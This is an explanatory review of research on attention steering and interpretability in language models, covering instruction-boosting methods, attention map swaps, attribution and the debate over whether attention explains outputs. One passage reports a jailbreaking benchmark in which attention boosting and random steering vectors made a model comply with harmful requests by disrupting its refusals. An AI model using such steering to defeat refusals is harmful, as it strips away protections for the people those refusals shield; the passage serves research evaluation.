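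Position encoding is another complication, because many current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Torop and colleagues leave this out of their proof and say that minor modifications would cover it. The bonus is still the same for every token if the software adds u after the rotation, but if it adds u before, the bonus varies with distance and the map can change. A model with a learned bias that absorbs spare attention also breaks the cancellation, since the bias gets no bonus.

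Torop and colleagues then tested query steering against value steering. To measure truthfulness, they used one test that showed the model two answers to choose from and another that let it answer freely. They scored the free answers by whether they were both true and informative.

| | No steering | Queries | Values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two choices | 72.0% | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.4% |
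| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | 46.1% | 65.8% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, two choices | 83.5% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, free answers | 67.5% | 75.7% | 82.7% | 86.4% |

Steering queries worked better than steering values when the right answer was already in the prompt, though only slightly in Gemma, and worse when the model had to write the answer itself. Torop and colleagues tuned the strength of each method separately, so the comparison is between each method at its best. They suggest that moving attention helps most when the prompt contains alternatives to choose between. A prompt that ends in "Reply in verse." contains only one style, so if they are right, a change in values might matter more than a change in the attention map.

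### Swapping maps between runs

Experiments that freeze or swap whole attention maps have given conflicting results. In one 2026 steering study, freezing the attention weights reduced the effect far less than freezing the values did. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found a much larger role for the attention weights in looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times.

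Wu and colleagues' smaller models take a list of links between the nodes of a graph and output the node eight steps from a given start. The models run the same two layers six times. The researchers kept these layers fixed and trained a linear layer to adjust the internal state before one more pass, so that the model moves one step further along the graph. Across three models, accuracy on this extra step averaged 39.2% without the adjustment and 99.7% with it.

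They then copied only the attention weights of the second layer's four heads, at the answer position, from the steered run into the unsteered one. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 61.6%, which is 37% of the gain from steering. Copying the unsteered weights into the steered run lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%, which removed 52% of the gain. As in the arithmetic above, the two percentages need not be equal.

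The effect was stronger in Ouro, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters. It read a series of sentences about people passing a letter on, and had to say who held it after eight transfers. Full steering produced 251 correct answers out of 256. Copying in only the steered maps of 16 heads produced 248, while the unsteered model gave none. Copying only the values also produced none, as did copying maps from an unrelated example, from the wrong pass or from other heads. These controls rule out the possibility that disturbing the maps in just any way would have produced the right name.

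Another of their experiments more directly separates where a head reads from what it copies. In the first run, node C leads to D, and the model is about to read C. In the second, C leads to E, but the model is about to read node A, which leads to B. Copying the head's attention map from the first run into the second should make the head read C there, so the model answers E. Copying the head's whole output instead should carry over the answer D. Copying the map produced E in 77.8% of cases in the graph models and 71.1% in Ouro. Copying the output produced D in 80.9% and 93.8%, respectively.

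The same design would work for style. One prompt could list "1: verse, 2: letter" with the instruction to use style 1, and another could list "1: speech, 2: prose" with the instruction to use style 2. If some heads retrieve the chosen style, copying their attention maps from the first run into the second should produce a speech, while copying their outputs should produce verse.

However, the graph and letter tasks favour attention weights. The answer is already in the input, so choosing where to read is almost the same as choosing the answer. The linear layer also acts on each token separately, so only attention can move information between tokens. By contrast, a vector that pushes the residual stream towards verse doesn't need to retrieve anything from the input. This difference could explain much of the conflict between the two results, although nobody seems to have run both kinds of freezing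 on both kinds of task.

### Raising attention to an instruction

The second kind of experiment deliberately changes attention. Three methods for making models follow instructions do this, and they differ in which heads they change and by how much.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, proposed PASTA. In selected heads, it multiplies every attention weight outside the instruction by α = 0.01 and rescales the row to add up to 1. If m is the head's attention to the instruction, the new share is

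m / [m + α(1 − m)]

A head with m = 0.20 ends up at 0.96. To choose the heads, the researchers steer one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, then keep the heads that rank highly on every task. For a model with 1,024 heads and four tasks, this takes about four million trials. In LLaMA 7B, steering worked best with 50 to 100 heads.

Two of their tasks put the instruction at the end of the prompt, where a suffix would go. One asked for a person's occupation in JSON. With PASTA, LLaMA 7B's rate of valid JSON rose from 60.0% to 96.6%, and its rate of right answers in that format rose from 54.9% to 85.1%. But when the researchers chose the heads without using this task, valid JSON still rose to 88.2% while right answers fell to 49.1%. In GPT-J, even with the task included, valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5% while right answers fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Steering every head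 did worse on this task than not steering at all.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, avoid selecting heads. Their method, SpotLight, sets a target share T, such as 0.10, for every head in every layer. Where a head gives the instruction less than T, SpotLight adds log(T/m) to the scores of the instruction's tokens, which changes the share to

T / (T + 1 − m)

This always falls slightly short of the target. When T is 0.10, the shortfall is less than a tenth of the target. Heads already above the target stay as they are.

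On a benchmark of checkable instructions, such as a minimum number of words, SpotLight was tested in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It raised the share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 42% to 51%, compared with 44% for PASTA. Over five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 9.3% with SpotLight and 18.2% without it. On another benchmark, SpotLight made models follow requests for particular topics, styles and sentiments more closely, but not requests to be helpful or supportive. With an extreme target, the output became incoherent.

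InstABoost, by Guardieiro and colleagues, also acts on every head but adds the same constant B in each. This multiplies the odds that a head attends to the instruction by M = e^B, and they try values of M up to 20. The following calculation compares the three methods on heads that give the instruction very little, some or a lot of attention.

| Share before | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, T = 0.10 | InstABoost, M = 5 |
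|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

SpotLight has its largest effect on heads that attended little to the instruction, including idle heads and heads that track the previous word. InstABoost mainly strengthens heads that already attended to it. PASTA drastically changes every head it steers, so those heads must be chosen carefully. PASTA multiplies the odds by 100, and this greater strength may also explain why steering all heads was harmful with PASTA but not with InstABoost.

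Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 8B, with the instruction before the question. The table shows average success by type of task, where 1 is the best possible score.

| | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| AI persona | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
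| Avoiding toxicity | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |

All three methods clearly helped with emotion, the attribute closest to a style. None of them improved question answering or toxicity. The large gain on jailbreaking, where the instruction tells the model to comply with harmful requests, is harder to interpret because steering with random vectors scored 0.825 on the same tasks. Some of the gain may therefore come from disrupting the model's refusals rather than from better use of the instruction.

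When answers got worse, they usually became less relevant. With a target of 0.40 and an instruction to sound sad, SpotLight's answer to "How do you define art?" expressed only sadness and did not define art. At 0.20 it still answered the question. InstABoost stayed on topic even at M = 19. Guardieiro and colleagues explain this as a competition between the instruction and the rest of the prompt, in which a large enough boost suppresses details that the answer needs. The table above suggests a more specific reason, which is that a target of 0.40 makes every head in the model put at least 0.29 of its attention on the instruction.

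In the running example, these results make it plausible that more attention to "verse" would produce more verse, at least in a model that sometimes ignores the request. They don't show that a reworded suffix or a steering vector works by raising attention. Either could act through the values instead, even if a change in attention would also change the answer.

### Attention that fades over a long answer

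Attention to a control and the control's influence both tend to fall as the answer gets longer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, measured both in GPT-2 Medium with a short control, such as "Very positive:", at the start of the prompt. With a decoding method called Air-Decoding, 96.1% of 64-token answers had the requested sentiment, compared with 89.1% of 512-token answers. In the 512-token answers, 92.5% of first halves had the right sentiment, but only 74.9% of second halves did.

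Attention to the control fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text, which is what happens if an average control token keeps the same advantage over other tokens. A five-token control that gets only its even share would have 0.10 of the attention at 50 tokens and 0.01 at 500. To slow the decline, Yang and colleagues add a bonus that grows with length to the control's attention scores in every head:

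bonus = α log(length of text / length of control)

With α = ½, the five-token control's share would be 0.26 at 50 tokens and 0.09 at 500, a drop by a factor of about three instead of ten. With α = 1, the share would approach one half.

At 512 tokens, the bonus raised sentiment accuracy from 64.6% to 73.3% for a plain prefix and from 89.1% to 94.3% for Air-Decoding. It also made Air-Decoding's text less natural as measured by perplexity, which rose from 21.7 to 33.7. Perplexity is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability.

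Several results weaken the case that fading attention caused the fading control. The plain prefix's accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 64.6% between 64 and 512 tokens, although attention to it kept falling. The bonus also helped at 64 tokens, where attention had faded little. At 256 tokens, a constant bonus gave the plain prefix higher accuracy than the length-dependent one (79.1% against 76.9%), with somewhat higher perplexity. Most of Air-Decoding's gain at that length came from a second change, which boosts attention to the prompt in a separate, uncontrolled copy of the model. Boosting attention to the control alone raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4%, and adding the second change raised it to 98.1%.

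More attention to the control strengthens it, but the experiments don't show how much of the late decline comes from lost attention. They also stop at 512 tokens and keep the control at the start. A suffix would similarly lose attention to a growing answer, though it begins closer to the answer. To test whether this loss weakens the suffix's effect, an analyst could restore attention to "verse" only from the tenth line onwards and check whether the later lines improve.

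### A strong effect on images and a null result on function words

Models that describe images provide the clearest case of attention controlling an answer. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave Qwen3-VL 8B six-panel comic strips and looked for heads that attend to the panel under discussion. They asked about each panel in turn, measured each head's attention from the last prompt token to that panel, and averaged over the six questions. They call the 100 highest-scoring of the model's 1,152 heads gaze heads.

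They then asked the model what was happening in the strip and forced the gaze heads to put all their image attention on one panel. The answer described that panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. The same intervention on random heads gave 14.6%. Applying it to all heads gave 0.9% because the output was nonsense. Redirecting only five gaze heads gave 36%.

The heads also controlled the description while the model was generating it. When Gandikota and Bau switched the target panel every 50 tokens, the model finished its current sentence and then described the new target. It still numbered the panels 1, 2, 3, even though it described them in the imposed order, so the numbering must depend on something other than which panel these heads attend to. Similarly, the heads that carry an answer's topic may have no effect on its form.

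Intervening on heads selected by how much their attention changed redirected the answer more often than the same intervention on heads picked by two earlier methods. Those methods select heads by how much attention they give to images, or how concentrated that attention is, in a single run. For a suffix, this favours selecting heads whose attention changes when the instruction changes over heads with a high suffix mass.

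The result doesn't hold for every model. Three other model families reached 63 to 69%, but two LLaVA models reached only 39% and 35%, and Bunny 3B reached 8%. In the models where it worked, the image encoder was trained together with the language model, while in the others it was kept fixed. Gandikota and Bau offer this difference as an explanation, but only as a hypothesis.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation pass information along a sentence. They raised the attention scores of all such tokens by up to 2 in every layer and head. At the largest increase, attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%.

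There was no reliable benefit. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement. OPT 1.3B improved slightly at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at 40 to 90, for a net effect near zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to five percentage points.

The experiment has several limits, most of which Dangal and Shakya acknowledge. All four models are base models, not trained to follow instructions, and have under 3.5 billion parameters. The Llama results rest on two random seeds each. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, but much of the null result concerns tokens 40 to 90 positions back, where attention may barely have changed.

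The rise is also oddly small, given that adding 2 to a token's attention score multiplies its weight before rescaling by 7.4. Attention to these tokens would rise by only 16 to 24% if they already held about 80% of the attention in a row, which seems high for a model with a strong attention sink at the first token. The results are in percentage points of "degradation", which the paper uses for both the fall of attention with distance and worse predictions, so it is hard to tell how much the model's predictions changed.

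Dangal and Shakya support their conclusion with a second test, in which a model has to pick the right name out of four. Attention fell faster with distance in Llama 3.2 1B than in OPT 1.3B, and at 80 tokens Llama succeeded in 58.5% of trials and OPT in 84.0%. They read this as evidence that fading attention doesn't predict retrieval. But the model whose attention faded more did worse, as we would expect if the two were linked. Their better evidence is that both models improved with distance while attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

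### What may separate the successes from the failures

The comic strips and the function words differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can only suggest explanations. The most convincing is that a shift in attention matters when the new target contains something different that the answer can use. Each comic panel has its own content, so reading a different panel gives a different answer. Doubling the attention on a comma may add little useful information. Dangal and Shakya found that inserting new commas at clause boundaries hurt predictions less than inserting random words. They similarly suggest that function words help through what the model computes at their positions, not through the attention they later receive.

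This fits the other results. Query steering did relatively well when the prompt listed the possible answers, and swapped maps worked where the answer was one of several names in the text. Boosting an instruction is an intermediate case because the answer needs the instruction's content, but the model usually picks that content up without the boost. The benefit therefore depends on how often the model would otherwise fail to follow the instruction.

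The size of the shift and the choice of heads probably matter as well. The comic experiment moved all of the image attention in 9% of the heads. The function-word experiment made a small average change in every head, including many where the change could only do harm or have no effect. A larger shift in a few well-chosen heads might still produce an effect in the function-word experiment.

For the running example, these considerations lead to a fairly direct test. Suppose control raises the suffix's share in a group of heads from 0.20 to 0.40 and the answer becomes more like verse. The analyst can produce the same shift without the control, by adding a constant to the suffix's attention scores in those heads:

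B = log[(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.20 / 0.80)] = 0.98

If this raises the verse score about as much as the control did, the shift in attention is enough to explain the change. If the score barely moves, the control must have worked mainly through something else, such as the values. The same boost to "Reply in words." should not change the verse score, and a boost of equal size to the question's tokens shows how much any redistribution of attention disturbs the answer. Measuring the suffix's share again at the first, tenth and thirtieth words is also important, because otherwise a null result could mean only that the attention never moved.

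A constant boost only approximates the control's attention map, because it takes attention from all other tokens in proportion to how much each had. Swapping in the stored map is more exact but requires the same answer text in both runs. The boost works even while the model writes freely, so the analyst can read the answers and check whether they are in verse and still about time.

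## What attention maps can and cannot explain

An analyst can test whether attention affects the answer by boosting or swapping it. Many people who plot attention maps skip this test and treat the map itself as an explanation, concluding, for example, that the model wrote verse because it attended to "verse". Researchers debated this practice in 2019, using evidence from text classifiers. Most of these were recurrent models, which read a text word by word and update a running summary at each step. An attention layer then averaged the summaries, and the model assigned a label such as "positive review". Only some of the arguments apply to decoder-only models.

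### The case against attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained such models to judge film reviews, identify diagnoses in hospital notes, answer questions and decide whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

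"Attention Is Not Explanation" tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether changing the weights changes the prediction. Neither held consistently. For the first test, the paper ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word. In recurrent models, Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the dataset. Agreement was similarly weak when words were ranked by how much deleting each one changed the prediction. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, agreement with the gradients was much closer, from 0.48 to 0.84.

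They then kept the trained model fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacements highlighted "was", yet the model's score was 0.01 both times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights was often close to its maximum of 0.69. The main exception was when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Moving the attention did change that prediction, probably because a few words in the notes clearly indicated the diagnosis.

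In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the more modest claim that attention at least ranks the inputs to the attention layer correctly. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. In one family of models, the researchers removed either the input with the highest weight or a random input, and rescaled the remaining weights. In 84 to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the predicted class.

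Next they removed items in ranked order until the prediction changed. Sixteen of their models had an encoder, a stage that mixes information between words before the attention layer. In all sixteen, cases where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered cases where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, and it took far fewer removals to change the prediction.

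Both papers therefore identify mixing as a likely cause of the problem. Once an encoder has spread the content of "waste" over the neighbouring words, it matters little which of them the attention layer attends to.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

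For a fairer test, they trained a complete second model to copy the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each text, the training minimised

loss = TV(new predictions, old predictions) − λ KL(new attention ‖ old attention)

where TV is total variation, KL is another measure of the distance between distributions, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. This was harder than choosing weights text by text, but it still worked. On film reviews, one such model had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original's attention and an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at best 1) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

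They also tested whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word equal weight. This lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. When equal weights work about as well as learned ones, we would expect other weights to work too.

A simple model that saw each word in isolation classified film reviews with an F1 of 0.905 when given the original model's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend to different words. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

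The objection to detached weights is partly right, because weights that no trained model would produce are a poor alternative explanation of what the model did. But replacing the weights in a fixed model is a legitimate causal test, of the same kind as a map swap. If the prediction doesn't change, it did not depend on the exact placement of those weights. The test with isolated words has a different weakness, since weights that help another model may not be the ones the original model used.

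Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation is one that people find reasonable, while a faithful one identifies what caused the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that rival explanations do not refute a plausible one, and that testing plausibility requires human judges, whom Jain and Wallace did not use. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that rival attention weights are a problem for faithful explanations, and their own trained models confirm that such weights exist. SelfControl's maps of attention to "Merlin" are plausible, but nobody has shown that they are faithful.

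### What carries over to decoders

Dangal and Shakya, whose function-word experiment extended the dispute to decoders, note that earlier studies dealt largely with encoder models and classification. Attention is a better candidate for explaining what a decoder does than what a recurrent network does. A recurrent network moves information between words before its attention layer acts, so that layer can be nearly redundant. Because a decoder moves information between positions only through attention, its attention as a whole cannot be redundant, though any single head can be.

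A decoder's output is also harder to leave unchanged when the attention weights change, because it includes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A two-class model outputs one number for a whole text, which many different weightings can reproduce. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that even in the 2019 experiments, shuffling the weights disturbed the predictions more in the most open-ended task, answering questions about news articles.

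The mixing of information from different words is at least as serious a problem, because it happens again in every layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT, using gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position. The median contribution of the position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other word contributed more than the position's own word at 30% of positions.

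A simple linear map could still identify 93% of the original words from their last-layer vectors. A column labelled "verse" in a late attention map therefore refers to a position that still encodes "verse", but a head attending there may be using other information from that position. The exact percentages probably differ in decoders, where a position can take in information only from earlier tokens.

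### Different maps with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that, in long texts, different attention weights can give a head exactly the same output. Let δ_j be the change in the weight on token j. The output stays the same if

Σ_j δ_j = 0 and Σ_j δ_j v_j = 0

If value vectors have d_v entries, these are d_v + 1 equations. A row with more than d_v + 1 tokens has more unknowns than equations, so nonzero solutions exist, and adding a small enough one to the weights keeps them all positive.

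Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional values of 0, 1 and 2. The attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. The total variation between these rows is 0.40, which is a large shift in attention, but it does not affect later parts of the model because the output is the same.

With 128 entries per value vector, a row of 500 tokens allows at least 371 independent changes of this kind. A row of 50 tokens, like the running example's 20-token prompt and 30-token answer, normally allows none. But at any length, weight can shift with almost no effect, for example from one attention sink to another.

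The proof requires only that the alternative weights be positive and add up to 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that a real head must also be able to produce them from queries and keys of limited size. This excludes many alternatives, so the weights are more identifiable than the original proof suggests, though they may still not be unique. A decoder with cached keys probably has even less freedom, because the head can vary only its query, which usually has as many entries as there are conditions on the output.

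None of this makes the map inaccurate. The head did compute those particular weights. The result undermines the step from "the map changed" to "the head's output changed", which an analyst can check directly by computing

Σ_j (A_after[t,j] − A_before[t,j]) v_j W_O

with the values from one run. If this vector is close to zero, the shift in attention had almost no effect on what the head wrote.

Brunner and colleagues instead subtract the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, effective attention matched raw attention in texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged more as texts grew longer. It also removed a peak of attention to separator tokens in the middle layers. Effective weights can be negative, so they are awkward to plot. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that remains a probability distribution. For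 comparing two runs, the direct calculation is simpler than either version.

### Is the head the right unit?

The software stores one map per head, but the model need not divide its work that way. One head can attend to two tokens for unrelated reasons. Its attention score is a product of a query and a key, and both come from residual stream vectors that are sums of many contributions. If x_t is the sum of parts x_t^a and x_j is the sum of parts x_j^b, then

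score[t,j] = Σ_a Σ_b (x_t^a W_Q) · (x_j^b W_K) / √d

which is exact if the layer normalisation divisors keep their actual values. Each term shows how much one earlier component's contribution at the answer position and another's at "verse" add to the score.

Suppose "verse" scores 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from a match between "an answer is about to begin" and "this word names a form", and 0.4 from being recent. The full stop scores 1.9, of which 1.8 comes from being recent. The two tokens get nearly equal weights, but replacing "verse" with a neutral word would mainly affect the score at that position. Terms that are equal for every token cancel in the softmax, so the analyst should subtract each term's average across the row before ranking the terms. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components, so this split is practical for a few heads but not for a whole model.

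Several heads can also share one function, and the function-vector experiments suggest this is common for instructions. If ten heads each copy a tenth of the verse instruction, no single attention map stands out, but the sum of the heads' suffix contributions may.

### Learning which heads to trust

These problems are reasons not to take any single attention map, or an average of all maps, at face value. Attention weights may still contain enough information to predict what the model depends on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows that they often do, once we have worked out how far to trust each head.

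Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient θ and scores a piece of the input, s, by

score(s) = Σ_l,h θ_lh M_lh(s)

where M_lh(s) is the head's average attention mass on s over the answer, measured as for the suffix. Training works as follows:

1. Take 2,000 prompts with the model's own answers.
2. For each prompt, make 32 copies in which each token of the context is hidden with probability ½, by blocking attention to it in every head and layer.
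3. Measure the probability of the original answer each time.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

This requires about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

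In the earlier example, head A gives 0.20 of its attention to the suffix and 0.10 to the question, while head B gives 0.40 and 0.55. A plain average ranks the question higher, at 0.325 against 0.30. Weighting the heads by their coefficients, 3 for head A and 0.2 for head B, ranks the suffix higher, at 0.68 against 0.41.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with averaged attention, with gradients, and with a separate model fitted to each example using 32 to 256 removals. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring pieces, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. They tested summaries and answers based on supplied documents from Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the written reasoning of a distilled DeepSeek model.

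AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and performed about as well as the example-by-example method with many removals. This held even in Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Training AT2 on a general dataset worked about as well as training it on the task itself. Keeping only the passages AT2 scored highest also improved answers to questions that came with many irrelevant passages.

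This is the best evidence that attention weights can support faithful attributions, meaning ones that predict the effect of removing text. It is weaker evidence about individual heads. If two heads always attend to the same tokens, swapping their coefficients doesn't change the predictions. Hiding a token from every head also stops other tokens from relaying its information, so a head can get a high coefficient by attending to the same words as the heads that do the copying. The high coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across layers in the other two models.

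Cohen-Wang and colleagues note two further limits. The scores are additive, so they miss interactions between pieces of text. Attention also affects the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the token the model goes on to produce. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, heads will probably attend to words relevant to both.

It would be safer to retrain the coefficients for a style suffix, because the training prompts mostly asked for information from a document. The heads that show which sentence a fact came from may not be the ones that carry an instruction such as "Reply in verse." An analyst could hide instructions as well as facts and measure the probability of answers in the requested style.

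### Testing attention maps against other attributions

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares a much cruder use of attention, the raw weights in the last layer, with gradient-based and other scores on sentiment, yes-or-no questions, story questions and biographies.

The test randomly blanks out tokens, with probabilities based on their scores, and measures how much the next-token distribution changes. Sufficiency is high if keeping the high-scoring tokens preserves the prediction. Comprehensiveness is high if removing them changes it. An earlier version of the test favoured methods that give high scores to many words, because these methods kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17, and random scores had higher sufficiency (0.132 against 0.052).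 Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, then averaging over many shares.

| | Attention | Random | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sufficiency | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comprehensiveness | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.919 |
| Mistral 7B, sufficiency | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.467 |
| Mistral 7B, comprehensiveness | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.520 |
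| Llama 3.1 70B, sufficiency | 0.619 | 0.510 | 0.619 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, comprehensiveness | 0.416 | 0.377 | 0.420 |

Attention is close to the best method on sufficiency and is the best in the largest model. In Llama 3.1 8B, its average comprehensiveness is worse than random only because of the yes-or-no questions, where all scores are several times larger than elsewhere and dominate the average. Over the other four datasets, attention averages 0.57, compared with 0.50 for random. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines attention with gradients and has the best comprehensiveness in all three models. It has an advantage because they used comprehensiveness to choose how many layers it uses for each model and dataset. Over those four datasets, it averages 0.55, slightly below attention.

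In another version of the test, Huang and Chan froze the attention maps at their values for the intact text, so that blanking a token changed only the content that heads copied from it. Several methods then consistently beat attention, but only slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best sufficiency score was 0.584, compared with 0.569 for attention. They conclude that some attended words have little effect on the output, as one would expect of attention sinks.

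Raw attention is therefore a mediocre attribution method in decoders, though it is somewhat informative. These tests used only the last layer, so they provide little evidence about the middle-layer heads that carry instructions.

### Matching claims to evidence

How much an analyst can claim depends on the kind of evidence. The table covers head A in a hypothetical case where control has turned a prose answer into verse.

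| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Head A gave the suffix 0.20 of its attention at this position. | What it copied, and whether that mattered |
| Contribution score | What head A copied from the suffix directly favours "O" over "Time". | Effects through later layers, and whether the answer would change without it |
| Knockout of head A's attention to the suffix | The verse score depends on this link in the prompts tested. | What the link carries; after a null result, whether redundancy or self-repair hid its role |
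| Map swap between runs with and without control | The change in where head A attends causes a measured part of the change in the score. | Why its attention moved, and how much the values contributed |

A low contribution score needs particular caution, because scores based on output words don't capture directions in the residual stream that hardly affect the logits. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found that such directions can matter for using the prompt. They took the 5% of directions with the least effect on the logits and shuffled that part of the residual stream between token positions in four layers. They left the first token alone, so the attention sink stayed intact.

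The questions came with a passage that contradicted a well-known fact. Qwen3 8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases before the shuffle and 22% after. Shuffling other directions, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction, left the figure at 81%. The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the preference fell from 83% to 65%. It is unknown whether style instructions also use these directions. If a head wrote only to them, its direct score would be near zero even though it might affect the whole answer.

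Everyday descriptions often combine several rows of the table. For example, "Control made the model attend to the instruction, so it wrote verse" contains three claims: attention to the suffix rose, control rather than the new text raised it, and the rise produced the verse. Testing the first claim requires maps from both runs, testing the second requires the same answer text in each run, and testing the third requires a map swap or an equivalent boost in attention.
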